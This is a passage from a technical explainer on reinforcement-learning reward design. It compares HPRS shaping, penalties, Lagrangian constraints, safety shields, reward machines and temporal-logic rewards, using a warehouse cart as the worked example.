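| Humanoid | 99 (23) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 74 (28) |

Two other baselines computed the reward from a temporal logic formula for the whole task, and neither succeeded in more than 49% of runs on any benchmark.

HPRS was the most consistent of the methods that start from a specification. On the comfort-weighted measure, it was always within five percentage points of the best result. The comparison is fair to the expert rewards because Berducci and colleagues tuned one of their two learning algorithms on those rewards and used published settings for the other.

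HPRS's advantage over expert rewards comes largely from the comfort requirements. The expert reward had a higher success rate on Ant and a much higher one on the humanoid, where HPRS agents met the safety requirement in 99% of runs but missed the target in a quarter of them. HPRS greatly raised the walker's success rate only on difficult ground.

Weighted sums did just as well on the easier tasks, so multiplication isn't always necessary. On the humanoid, agents trained with the sums usually stayed upright but never reached their destination. This fits the idea that a sum lets an agent collect safety and comfort scores without making progress. It doesn't explain why the walkers violated their safety requirement in more than half of the runs on flat ground. The sums were also sensitive to the choice of weights. On Ant, changing from equal to decreasing weights cut the success rate from 73%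 to 7%.

### What the comfort terms changed

Berducci and colleagues also trained agents with HPRS after removing the comfort requirements, to test whether the lowest rank has any effect. The table gives the average percentage of steps on which some of the comfort conditions held.

| Comfort condition | With comfort terms | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Walker on flat ground: body near level | 80 | 33 |
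| Walker on difficult ground: body near level | 70 | 29 |
| Driving a lap: smooth control | 70 | 32 |
| Driving a lap: at or below maximum speed | 99 | 36 |
| Driving a lap: at or above minimum speed | 48 | 89 |
| Following a car: not too close | 55 | 85 |
| Following a car: not too far away | 90 | 61 |
| Ant: limited effort | 59 | 2 |

Most comfort scores rose, some by a lot, but *HPRS* overstates the result when it concludes that the comfort terms helped in every task. The lander's scores were between 97% and 99% with and without them. The cart-pole task was supposed to test a conflict, because the pole has to tip out of balance to pass under an obstacle. Yet the agents satisfied the balance condition on 100% of steps, to the nearest percent, with and without the comfort term, so this benchmark provides little evidence about how the method handles conflicts.

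When two conditions form a range, it helps to combine them. A car can't be too close and too far away at once, so the percentage of time it spends at a comfortable distance is the sum of the percentages for the two conditions minus 100. This gives 45% with the comfort terms and 46% without, because the agent is too far away less often but too close more often. The same calculation for speed shows an improvement, from 25% without the comfort terms to 47% with them, although the car now drives too slowly about half the time.

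The slower driving also helps to explain where the comfort came from. A slow lap earns less discounted primary reward than a fast one, so the agents weren't simply choosing the more comfortable of several equally optimal policies. Either they hadn't finished learning or the shaping had changed the objective. The journal experiments don't test which, but one could train agents for much longer with γ in the shaping formula and a terminal potential of zero. If comfort then faded, the original agents were comfortable because the shaping rewarded it, not because the method preserves the primary reward's optimal policies.

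### From the simulator to a model car

Berducci and colleagues also ran two of the driving policies on F1TENTH cars, which are one-tenth-scale racing cars. Each policy received a laser scan, a noisy speed estimate, and recent observations and actions, and set a speed and steering angle ten times a second. For the lap task, the agents trained in a simulator on copies of two tracks, 21 and 52 metres long, then drove on the real version of the shorter one. The car-following task used a single 13.5-metre track.

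Simulators never match the real car exactly, so the training randomly varied properties of the simulated car, including its top speed (from 3.5 to 4 metres per second), steering response and speed sensor noise.

The car completed a full lap of the real track, and in the other task it followed a leading car at a safe distance. *HPRS* suggests that the smaller steering angles and smoother controls made this transfer possible. That is plausible, since real motors can't follow rapidly changing commands. But the paper reports no success rates for the real cars and no real-world runs of policies trained on other rewards, so it is unclear how much of the transfer was due to HPRS and how much to the randomised training.

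### When to keep a primary reward

Keeping a primary reward makes sense if the task has a success signal that the designer trusts, such as delivery of a box, and everything else is there to guide the agent toward it. The designer can then experiment with the guidance without changing the task, as long as the conditions of the shaping theorem hold. The designer can also use the signal to judge the agent independently of the guidance.

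An extra reward may help little once an agent has already trained on a useful primary reward. *CARE-Drive* (2026) trained a driving model for five more epochs from the same checkpoint on its original reward, a driving score called PDMS, with and without an extra reward for safe progress. The model scored 88.738 with the original reward alone and at best 88.840 with the extra reward. Doubling the extra reward's weight lowered the score to slightly below 88.738.

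A designer who keeps a primary reward and protects it exactly gives the agent no lasting incentive to meet the requirements that this reward leaves out. Those requirements can only break ties or shape what the agent learns during training. This is fine for requirements that serve as guidance, but not for those that people want met for their own sake. For example, passengers care about a smooth ride, but not about whether the car stays close to the centre line, as long as it is safe. HPRS puts both requirements into the potential with the same "encourage" operator, although only the centre line is clearly guidance.

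Treating guidance as part of the task can also produce unwanted behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that a reward for staying near the centre line, combined with safety rewards, may lead a car to follow slow traffic indefinitely. The survey repeats the rule of thumb that reward designers should "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them."

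If comfort is a real requirement, it belongs in the primary reward. One option is to give the agent the metric F as its reward at the end of each run and shape it with the HPRS potential, using a single γ and a terminal potential of zero. The state would have to record how comfortable the run has been so far. The shaping guarantee would then cover safety, target and comfort together. However, the agent would maximise the average of F, which has the weakness seen with the lander. Berducci and colleagues used F only for evaluation, so their experiments don't show how well an agent would learn from it.

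Dropping the separate primary reward makes sense when no single event counts as success, such as when the task is to keep several quantities in a chemical plant within comfortable ranges. HPRS requires exactly one target, so it can't express this task directly. Without a primary reward, the requirement scores define the objective, so the designer has no fixed reward whose optimal policies shaping could preserve through policy invariance.

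Combining everything into one reward also makes it harder to tell whether the agent is succeeding. In Freitag and colleagues' mobile robot experiments, agents trained with one of the algorithms on the full reward from the start earned slightly more of that reward than agents that had learned the task first, largely by making smaller movements over slightly longer episodes. They reached the goal no more often. On the robot-arm tasks, raising the weight on behaviour to 0.75 brought success close to 0% with either training method, even though the task reward was still part of the sum. A designer who uses a combined reward should therefore record task success and each kind of violation separately.

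Neither choice makes safety a hard requirement. Agents trained with HPRS violated at least one safety requirement in up to 15% of test runs, depending on the benchmark. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) therefore uses HPRS only for the target and comfort requirements and turns the safety requirements into constraints.

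## Requirements that may not be traded away

The warehouse cart must stand still while an alarm sounds, however long that delays it. Neither a weighted sum nor HPRS enforces this. For a hard requirement, a designer can set a penalty so large that breaking the requirement never increases the total reward, end the episode at the first violation, limit the expected number of violations separately from the reward, or remove the forbidden actions.

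### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose the cart loses 0.1 reward at each step, as in the smart factory, and ignoring the alarm saves k steps. A one-off penalty P for ignoring it makes stopping worthwhile if P > 0.1k. If the alarm lasts six steps, P must exceed 0.6.

The penalty applies only when the program that computes the rewards detects the violation. If the detection probability is q, the expected penalty is qP, and the condition becomes P > 0.1k/q. With q = 0.25, a six-step alarm needs a penalty above 2.4, and a sixty-step alarm needs one above 24. The same formula applies if the cart's microphone is unreliable and q is the probability that the alarm is real.

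Alarms of unpredictable length need a larger penalty than their average length would require. Suppose an alarm lasts 6 steps nine times out of ten and 100 steps otherwise, and the penalty P is 2. A cart that waits out the alarm loses 1.54 in reward on average, which is less than P. But if the alarm is still sounding after six steps, the cart can infer that 94 more are coming. Waiting would then lose it another 9.4, so it drives off and takes the penalty. P must exceed 9.4 to prevent this.

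Penalizing every step of movement during an alarm mostly solves this problem. Each such step saves 0.1, so any penalty above 0.1/q is enough, however long the alarm lasts. Deadlines are an exception. If the reward for delivery is 10 and one forbidden step lets the cart deliver just before the time limit, that step gains about 10.

A violation may also come long after the decision that made it unavoidable, as when a car is going too fast to stop for a pedestrian. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculate the penalty for such cases. In their model, an agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there and receives −C at every step. Safe actions are always better if

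C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest ordinary rewards and H is the longest possible delay between the point of no return and the violation. With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, the total penalty, C/(1 − γ), must exceed 10.6 for a delay of 10 steps and 173 for a delay of 100. The result assumes that actions have no random effects and that the designer knows a bound on the delay.

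*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) allows for chance in tasks where reaching an unsafe state ends the episode. Its penalty is (r_max − r_min) × D/K. D is the longest average time that any policy takes to finish from any state. K is the "controllability", roughly the smallest difference that a choice between policies can make to the probability of finishing safely. If slippery floors halve K, the penalty doubles. *ROSARL* also states that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe. This can't be true in general, because a cart whose shortest route is already safe needs no penalty. D and K are hard to know in advance, so the algorithm estimates the penalty during training from the agent's predictions of its return.

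### When a penalty is too large

A very large penalty would satisfy all these conditions, but it can teach the agent to do nothing. Suppose that early in training, a cart delivers its box on 5% of trips and hits a shelf on 60%. If a delivery earns 10 points, a collision loses P points, and we ignore step costs, moving earns 0.5 − 0.6P on average and standing still earns 0. Standing still therefore scores higher whenever P is above about 0.83.

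A trained cart might deliver in 99% of trips and hit a shelf in the other 1%, which makes driving worthwhile for any penalty below 990. But with a penalty between 0.83 and 990, the cart may never learn to drive well, because it gets no practice while standing still. Above 990, standing still is optimal. A designer who still wants the cart to drive doesn't regard the requirement about shelves as entirely hard.

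The point at which a penalty becomes too large varies between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests fixed multipliers on the cost of violations, from 0.3 to 1,000. The largest multiplier that kept the average return above 75% of its unpenalised level was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in two others.

### Ending the episode

Ending the episode at the first violation requires only a way to detect violations, and it guarantees that no episode contains more than one. The agent loses any reward it could still have earned, so the size of the penalty depends on the rest of the task.

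Ending the episode backfires when the rest of the task has a negative return. If delivery earns 1 point, each step costs 0.1 and the bay is 30 steps away, finishing the trip yields −2. A cart can avoid most of that loss by driving into the nearest shelf. Nangue Tasse and colleagues give a similar example in which each step costs 1, the goal is two steps away and an unsafe state is one step away. Without an extra penalty, the optimal policy enters the unsafe state. Ending the episode also doesn't deter a violation on the last step, when there is no later reward to lose.

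A reward for each step survived, or "alive bonus", removes the agent's incentive to end the episode early. Several standard robot simulations in which a fall ends the episode include one. Thomas and colleagues removed it from their tests because it already encoded the safety requirement. But the bonus can also teach a robot to collect points by standing still, as happened in the Hopper simulation.

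### A separate limit on violations

A constrained Markov decision process measures violations separately from the reward. It adds a cost function, which assigns a number to each step, and a limit d on the expected total cost J_C. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return J_R among those that stay within the limit. Costs are usually discounted like rewards, and each requirement can have its own cost function and limit. The designer still has to detect violations and choose a limit, but doesn't have to decide how much reward would offset a violation.

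Lagrangian methods find that price during training. They train the agent on

J_R − λ(J_C − d)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the current price of a violation. The program repeats three steps:

1. Train the agent for a while on its reward minus λ times its cost.
2. Estimate J_C from recent episodes.
3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a small step size.

The price rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below it.

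Suppose every trip includes a six-step alarm, and each step the cart moves during the alarm adds 1 to J_C. Let d = 0.6, η = 0.02 and λ = 0 at the start, with no discounting. Violations carry no penalty at first, so the cart ignores the alarm and J_C = 6. The update then raises λ to 0 + 0.02 × (6 − 0.6) = 0.108. Moving for one step of the alarm now saves 0.1 but incurs a penalty of 0.108, so the best policy is to stop.

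At the next update J_C is 0, so λ falls by 0.012 to 0.096, and ignoring the alarm again gives the higher penalized reward. The cart ignores it, which raises λ to 0.204. The cart then obeys the alarm for nine updates, until λ is back at 0.096. The cycle repeats, so the cart ignores the alarm in one round out of ten. Its average cost over the cycle is exactly 0.6, but training may stop at a policy that ignores every alarm.

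This example assumes that the agent finds the best policy before each update. Real agents change more gradually, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns of oscillation. One remedy is PID control, which Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel applied to the multiplier in 2020. The multiplier then depends on the current excess and how fast costs are rising, as well as on the accumulated excess. The settings still matter, and the OmniSafe library's documentation, *Lagrangian Methods*, warns that a large starting multiplier or step size can lead to low rewards, while small ones can lead to violations.

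A limit on expected violations can still allow some, and an agent that gains from violations will commit as many as the limit allows. In the example, the best policy within the limit ignores one alarm in ten, because obeying more often would take more time. Because the limit applies to an average, it also treats one violation in every trip the same as a hundred violations in one trip out of a hundred.

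Setting d = 0 rules out violations if the agent meets the limit exactly. In the example, λ would rise to 0.12 after one update and stay there, and the cart would obey every alarm. But if some collisions are unavoidable, J_C stays above 0 and λ grows without bound, which has the same effect as an enormous penalty. Even when the limit is achievable, the agent breaks the requirement during training until λ is large enough.

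### How penalties and constraints compare

In the alarm example, the cart ignores every alarm if the fixed penalty weight is below 0.1, obeys every alarm if it is above 0.1, and is indifferent at exactly 0.1. No fixed weight therefore reliably produces a cost of 0.6. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue this more generally in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*. A penalty weight sets the trade-off between reward and violations, not the level of compliance, so finding a suitable weight can take many training runs. Lowering the weight also relaxes the requirement while looking like routine tuning, whereas a change to a limit is easy to see.

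The main experiment by Ramirez and colleagues was on classification, not reinforcement learning. The average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights across six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. A Lagrangian method reached the target with 15 of 20 step sizes from the same range. It achieved 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the nearest penalty that met the requirement. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable penalty.

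When a requirement must never be broken, hitting an intermediate level matters less. Any penalty will work if it is large enough to deter violations and small enough to allow learning. The advantage of a constraint in this case is that the designer doesn't have to find that range.

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compared the approaches on eight simulated robot tasks, with two cost limits for each. They trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, picked the best one for each limit, and compared the results with those of agents trained using the update rule above or PID control. The table gives some of the average returns, with average costs in brackets.

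| Task | Cost limit | Best fixed multiplier | Basic update | PID control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals | 10 | 5.8 (8.5) | 6.6 (9.1) | 22.3 (27.5) |
| Pressing buttons | 10 | 0.3 (11.4) | 0.5 (7.8) | 3.8 (15.6) |
| Ant, speed limit | 25 | −2,602 (0.5) | 3,387 (27.8) | 3,332 (18.6) |
| Hopper, speed limit | 400 | 1,980 (429) | 1,683 (358) | 1,713 (347) |

Across the 16 combinations of task and limit, the average cost was within the limit in 12 cases with the basic update and in 9 with each of the other two. The basic update therefore did at least as well as a search over 25 penalties, but it exceeded the limit in a quarter of the cases, sometimes narrowly. Individual runs also varied widely. With a limit of 25 on the button task, PID control had an average cost of 24.85 and a standard deviation of 8.39, so some runs must have exceeded the limit. Spoor and colleagues call Lagrangian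 methods "not strict constraint enforcers by design" and ask whether to train with a stricter limit than the real one.

Other comparisons show that the effect of a fixed weight can be hard to predict. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), a penalty weight of 0.01 for entering lava reduced visits to nearly the minimum when the program added up the rewards before rescaling them. *MC-CPO* (2026) found that changing the penalties a hundredfold in a simulated tutoring system made no difference in the largest tests. In *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025), agents had to collect data and then reach assigned end points. They took an average of 18.1 steps with a Lagrangian penalty, 27.8 with no penalty and 105.8 with a large fixed penalty for failure.

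Constrained methods don't always prevent failures better than penalties do. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested their learned penalty on a robot navigation task in which any collision ended the episode. Two constrained methods with a cost limit of zero still had high failure rates. Agents trained with the learned penalty failed far less often but got lower returns.

### Constraining safety and shaping the rest

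Berducci and Grosu (2022) combine constraints with shaping in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Each safety requirement has a cost of 1 when the agent breaks it and 0 otherwise, and each cost has its own limit. The primary reward is the same as in HPRS, but the potential covers only the target and comfort, so a good comfort score can't offset a safety violation.

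Shaping doesn't change the costs, so it can't change which policies satisfy the limits. If the potential of the final state is zero, shaping also doesn't change the ranking of those policies. Berducci and Grosu use the same γ in the shaping formula as in the return, but they don't specify the potential of the final state.

An episode ends at the first violation, so its expected cost is the probability of a violation, discounted by how late it happens. At γ = 0.99, a limit of 0.1 on this cost allows a 27% chance of a violation at step 100.

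Their other contribution is a test that a new policy must pass before it replaces the old one. The program estimates the new policy's cost from episodes run with the old policy. It gives more weight to episodes whose actions the new policy would have been more likely to choose, a technique called importance sampling. It then calculates an upper confidence bound:

bound = average + t × (standard deviation)/√n

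Here n is the number of episodes and t comes from Student's t-distribution. The new policy replaces the old one only if the bound for every safety requirement is below a threshold, such as the old policy's estimated cost. Suppose the threshold is 0.10, the weighted costs average 0.08 and their standard deviation is 0.30. With 100 episodes, the bound is 0.13, so the program keeps the old policy. With 1,000 episodes, the bound is 0.096, so the new policy passes.

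The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, an update doesn't increase the expected cost of any safety requirement. An unsafe policy may therefore remain unsafe. The proof also assumes that the average costs follow a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when violations are rare. If the old policy's test episodes contain no violations, every weighted cost and the bound are 0, so any new policy passes, however dangerous. The algorithm can also test one candidate after another on the same episodes until one passes, so the chance of accepting a policy that increases a cost can exceed δ.

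Berducci and Grosu tested the shaping and the safe updates separately. To test the updates, they trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart near a target for 200 steps. With a suitable learning rate, the safe updates steadily reduced the agent's safety costs, but an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm learned faster. With a learning rate ten times as high, the ordinary algorithm's costs fluctuated widely, while the safe version kept improving with much less variation. These results come from five runs per setting on one simple task. Berducci and Grosu also describe a version that trains on predictions from a learned model, but they didn't test it for safe improvement.

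### Removing forbidden actions

A shield is a program that blocks unsafe actions before the agent can carry them out. If its model of the surroundings is correct, it can prevent violations from the first training episode, whatever the agent has learned. The alarm rule is easy to enforce because the shield only has to remove the four moves while the alarm sounds. Avoiding shelves is harder because the shield has to predict where each move might lead, including whether it would make a later collision unavoidable.

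A classical shield blocks every action that carries any risk of an eventual violation. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that this may rule out most actions. If its wheels occasionally slip, the cart may be unable to enter an aisle. A common alternative blocks only actions that are much riskier than the safest one available, but the small risks it allows can add up to more than the designer's limit.

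Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can keep the total risk within a limit and also never interfere with a safe policy. Suppose the limit is a 50% risk of crashing, and a coin toss sends the cart into one of two aisles, each with a shortcut that always causes a crash. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one aisle is within the limit, but one that takes it in both always crashes. When the cart is in one aisle, the shield can't observe what the policy would have done in the other. To guarantee the limit, it must block at least one of the shortcuts, even for a policy that would have avoided the other one.

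With several agents, blocking can cause deadlock, which is partly why Ritz and colleagues used penalties in their factory. When two carts meet head-on in a narrow aisle, a shield prevents a collision but gives neither cart a reason to back up, so both may wait forever without breaking a rule.

When agents can't communicate, each agent's shield must permit only moves that are safe whatever permitted moves the others make. For example, if two carts are next to the same empty square, either could safely enter it, but not both, so the shields must forbid at least one cart from entering.

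Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, measured the effects on small grids with many obstacles, where agents chose at random among their permitted actions. The results on a 4 × 4 grid were as follows:

| Agents and distance they can see | Shield | Collision | All reached targets | Shield found no safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
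| Two agents | None | 72.7% | 27.3% | – |
| Two agents, 2 squares | Conservative | 0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| Two agents, 2 squares | Permissive | 0% | 92.9% | 0% |
| Two agents, 0 squares | Permissive | 0% | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| Three agents, 1 square | Permissive | 0% | 25.6% | 41.4% |
| Three agents, 2 squares | Permissive | 0% | 53.3% | 2.2% |

The conservative shield prevented collisions mainly because it often forced agents to stay where they were. The permissive shield worked well when the agents could see enough, but otherwise it often couldn't find any action that was certain to be safe.

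Yang and Yoshida also trained two agents on a 3 × 3 grid. Collisions fell faster during training with a collision penalty than with only a reward for reaching targets, but the penalty didn't eliminate them, and slightly fewer runs reached the targets. Agents with a shield never collided. Combining the reward for reaching targets with the permissive shield gave the best results, whether the shield was active during training or added afterwards.

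Such a shield is difficult to build for larger systems. Ambadkar (2026), in a thesis summary also titled *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, notes that methods with strong formal guarantees don't scale to systems with many variables, while cost-based methods that scale allow many violations during training. Ambadkar's shields use a simplified model learned from data and add a safety margin for its errors, so their protection depends on how well the designer can bound those errors.

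## Requirements about order and time

The alarm rule can be checked at each moment by whether the cart is moving while the alarm sounds. Other requirements depend on the order of events. Suppose the cart starts at the loading bay, drives to a shelf where a worker puts a box on it, and brings the box back. The cart has no sensor that detects the box.

A reward based only on the cart's current square cannot describe this errand. For example, a cart that never leaves the bay would still collect a reward for being there. A policy based only on the current square also fails, because halfway along the corridor the cart should drive one way before the pick-up and the other way after it. The state therefore needs to record whether the cart has visited the shelf, just as it needed to record past collisions. With several such requirements, it is easier to write them in a formal language and let a program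 work out what to record.

### Three formulas about the cart

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about order and time. Its best-known version, linear temporal logic (LTL), adds a few operators to "and", "or", "not" and "if". "Eventually p" means p holds now or at some later step. "Always p" means p holds now and at every later step. "p until q" means q holds at some point and p holds at every step before that.

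Three requirements on the cart then look like this:

- **Errand:** eventually (shelf and eventually bay)
- **Alarm:** always (if alarm, then still)
- **Aisle:** (not in aisle 3) until green light

The "until" in the aisle formula requires the light to turn green at some point. If the light stays red, the run violates the formula even if the cart never enters the aisle. A designer who only wants to forbid early entry has to add "or always not in aisle 3".

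LTL originally describes runs that never end. Since episodes do end, designers often use a variant for finite runs, LTLf.

### Reward machines

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that tracks progress through a task and gives rewards on its transitions. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it by a finite set of states, a starting state, a set of terminal states, and rules for the next state and the reward. At each step, a "labelling function" translates what happened in the environment into a list of events, such as "shelf" or "collision", which the machine takes as input.

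In a simple reward machine, each transition gives a fixed reward. In the general version, the reward can also depend on the environment's state and the action. A simple reward machine for "pick up, then deliver" needs two non-terminal states and two terminal states.

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Cart reaches the shelf safely | Loaded | 0 |
| Empty | Collision | Failed | 0 |
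| Loaded | Cart reaches the bay safely | Done | 1 |
| Loaded | Collision | Failed | 0 |
| Empty or Loaded | Anything else | No change | 0 |

Toro Icarte and colleagues use the same machine for an office robot that has to fetch coffee and deliver it without stepping on decorations.

Reward machines can recognise any pattern that a regular expression can describe, including sequences, loops and alternatives. A machine with enough states can count up to ten collisions, but no reward machine can count without limit, because it has a finite number of states. Some temporal formulas have no exact reward, even with a reward machine, as the next section explains.

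### Learning on pairs of states

The errand's reward depends on the cart's past as well as its current square. The machine state records the relevant part of that past, so the agent can treat each pair of square and machine state as one state. A floor with 100 squares gives 200 working pairs, and the cart can learn to drive towards the shelf in "Empty" and towards the bay in "Loaded". Any standard learning algorithm works on the pairs and keeps its usual guarantees.

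The program can also use its knowledge of the machine to learn faster. After each real step, the method of counterfactual experiences works out what the machine would have done from each of its states and gives the agent all of these experiences to learn from. If an empty cart enters the bay, it earns nothing, but the agent also learns that a loaded cart would have earned 1 for the same move. The agent may therefore already know the way back to the bay by the time the cart finds the shelf.

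With a table of Q-values, this method still converges to an optimal policy. The reasoning assumes that the machine state does not affect how the cart moves. If the box made the cart slower, experiences from an empty cart would be misleading for a loaded one, and the load would have to become part of the environment's state.

Another method trains a separate policy for each transition of the machine and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. It learns quickly, but each separate policy ignores what comes next, so in the office, the robot goes to the nearest coffee machine even when another one would make the whole trip shorter.

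Toro Icarte and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated running robot, with 20 runs per task. In one task, the robot had 1,000 steps to run back and forth between two points. It completed about nine laps with counterfactual experiences and about six with separate policies. A standard algorithm that learned on the pairs alone was still no better than random after 30 million steps. In the other task, the robot had to pass a chain of checkpoints to reach a distant point. Separate policies did best in this task because each checkpoint gave them a reward, while counterfactual experiences did little to make the reward less sparse.

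### From formulas to machines

Designers can write reward machines by hand or have a language model write them, but a program can also compile them from formulas. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, in *LTL and Beyond*, start from a list of formulas, each with a reward, and proceed in two steps:

1. Translate each formula into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine that only accepts or rejects the run so far.
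2. Run all the automata side by side, and at each step add up the rewards of the formulas whose automata accept.

The combined machine has one state for each combination of automaton states. The errand formula needs three states, the alarm formula two and the aisle formula three, so the cart's machine has at most 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 states. In the worst case, the size of a single automaton grows double-exponentially with the length of its formula, but Camacho and colleagues note that existing tools work well in practice.

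The designer has to check when the compiled machine gives reward, which it does at every step where the run so far satisfies the formula. The errand formula remains true after the cart has returned, so the machine gives the reward again on every later step unless the episode ends. The alarm formula is true from the start until the first violation, so a reward of 0.1 for it is an alive bonus, and a cart that never moves receives it at every step.

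Camacho and colleagues avoid repeated rewards for delivering coffee by adding a clause that allows the robot to reach the office with coffee only on the last step. They also give a version in past-time logic, whose operators refer to earlier steps, so that the formula is true only at the first delivery. For the alarm, a designer could attach a reward of −1 to the past-time formula "the alarm is sounding and the cart is moving", which penalizes each step of movement during the alarm once.

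### Shaping from the machine alone

The errand's reward is still sparse, since the cart earns nothing until it has finished both legs. Camacho and colleagues and Toro Icarte and colleagues derive a potential from the machine automatically. They treat the machine as a tiny decision problem in which the agent can choose any transition, and solve it by value iteration. The program starts with a value of 0 for every machine state and repeatedly replaces it with the highest available sum of the transition's reward and γ times the value of the next state. At γ = 0.9, the values settle at

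v(Done) = v(Failed) = 0
v(Loaded) = 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1
v(Empty) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

A potential is normally an estimate of future return, which suggests Φ = v. Yet both papers print Φ = −v and explain that the minus sign encourages the agent to move towards completion. The table gives the shaping reward γΦ(next) − Φ(current) for each sign, excluding the ordinary reward of 1 for delivery. "No change" covers every step that leaves the machine state unchanged, whether or not the cart moves.

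| Transition | Φ = −v | Φ = v |
|---|---|---|
| No change while empty | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Pick-up | 0 | 0 |
| No change while loaded | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Delivery | 1 | −1 |
| Collision while empty | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Collision while loaded | 1 | −1 |

With the minus sign, the cart receives 0.09 for each step it waits, nothing for the pick-up and 0.9 for a collision. Policy invariance still holds. An empty cart that waits forever collects 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9, the same as one that crashes at once, and a delivery adds its own reward. But early in training, the large immediate reward for crashing can mislead the agent, as in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava experiment.

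Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that their robot gets a reward for breaking a decoration, which they attribute to the rule that all terminal states must have the same potential. With the plus sign, the terminal potentials are still equal, but a collision brings a penalty. When the reward for delivery is added, the total is exactly 0 for the pick-up and the delivery, and negative for everything else.

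Still, shaping with the minus sign sped up ordinary Q-learning and the counterfactual method in both of Toro Icarte and colleagues' grid worlds. This may be because they started every Q-value at 2, which is more than the robot can earn on the coffee task. Wiewiora's equivalence implies that using Φ = −v has the same effect as starting from 1.1 in "Empty" and 1 in "Loaded". The highest true values are 0.9 and 1, so the agent still has an incentive to try everything but has much less overestimation to correct. The plus sign would have raised the starting values to 2.9 and 3.

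Neural networks usually start with estimates near 0, where the minus sign makes the agent too pessimistic. Shaping lowered the performance of every method when agents learned several tasks at once in a continuous world where they had to touch moving balls in a given order. This result fits the explanation, but neither paper compares the two signs. The plus sign is the better choice when Q-values start near 0.

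Neither sign helps the cart find the shelf. The potential depends only on the machine state, so it is the same at every square on the way there.

### How strongly a run satisfies a formula

A true-or-false formula gives no credit for a near miss. Signal temporal logic replaces events with measurements and can add time limits, as in "within 15 steps, the speed exceeds 0.5". Each formula then has a robustness, a number for how strongly a run satisfies or violates it. Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, give the standard definition:

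- the robustness of "x > c" is x − c;
- "and" takes the minimum of its parts, and "always" takes the minimum over time;
- "or" takes the maximum of its parts, and "eventually" takes the maximum over time;
- "not" reverses the sign.

A run satisfies the formula if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative. Suppose the cart must always stay more than 0.2 metres from the shelves and eventually come within 1 metre of the bay.

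| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance (m) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Clearance − 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Distance to bay (m) | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 − distance | −7 | −5 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 |

The "always" requirement has a robustness of 0.1, the lowest number in its row. The "eventually" requirement has a robustness of 0.5, the highest in its row. The robustness of the whole specification is the smaller of the two, 0.1.

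That result depends entirely on the clearance at step 2. The score would still be 0.1 if the cart kept further from the shelves at every other step and stopped right at the bay. The worst requirement hides changes in all the others, an effect known as masking, which Singh and Saha call shadowing.

Masking is most harmful early in training. If the cart stops after step 2, four metres from the bay, its score is −3. If it also hits a shelf on the way, the clearance term falls to −0.2, but the total is still −3. The agent gets no information about collisions until it can come within 1.2 metres of the bay. The result also depends on the units, because the collision would determine the score if the distance to the bay were in kilometres and the clearance in metres.

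The agent also gets the robustness score late, because the minimum or maximum over a run isn't final until the run ends. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh object in *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications* that a single score for the whole run influences every state in it equally, so it doesn't show the agent which actions were good.

### Scores before the run is over

Balakrishnan and Deshmukh score short windows instead. They remove the outermost "always" or "eventually" from the formula and compute the robustness of what remains for each step, looking ahead only to the end of the window. The agent learns from these scores once the window is complete.

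They tested this on the task of balancing a pole on a cart, with windows of 15 steps. The usual reward is 1 for each step within generous limits and −10 otherwise, so an agent can let the cart drift slowly and still collect the full reward before time runs out. Their formula required the pole to stay within 2 degrees of upright, the cart to stay within 0.5 units of the centre, and the cart to come almost to rest repeatedly. Early in training, the agent with window scores kept the pole up longer than the agent with the usual reward. But the new reward also had stricter limits, and it combined conditions joined by "and" by multiplying their scores instead of taking the minimum, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the windows.

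Removing the outer operator gives "always near the bay" and "eventually near the bay" the same reward, which favours staying near the bay at every step. A short window also can't connect a pick-up with a delivery forty steps later.

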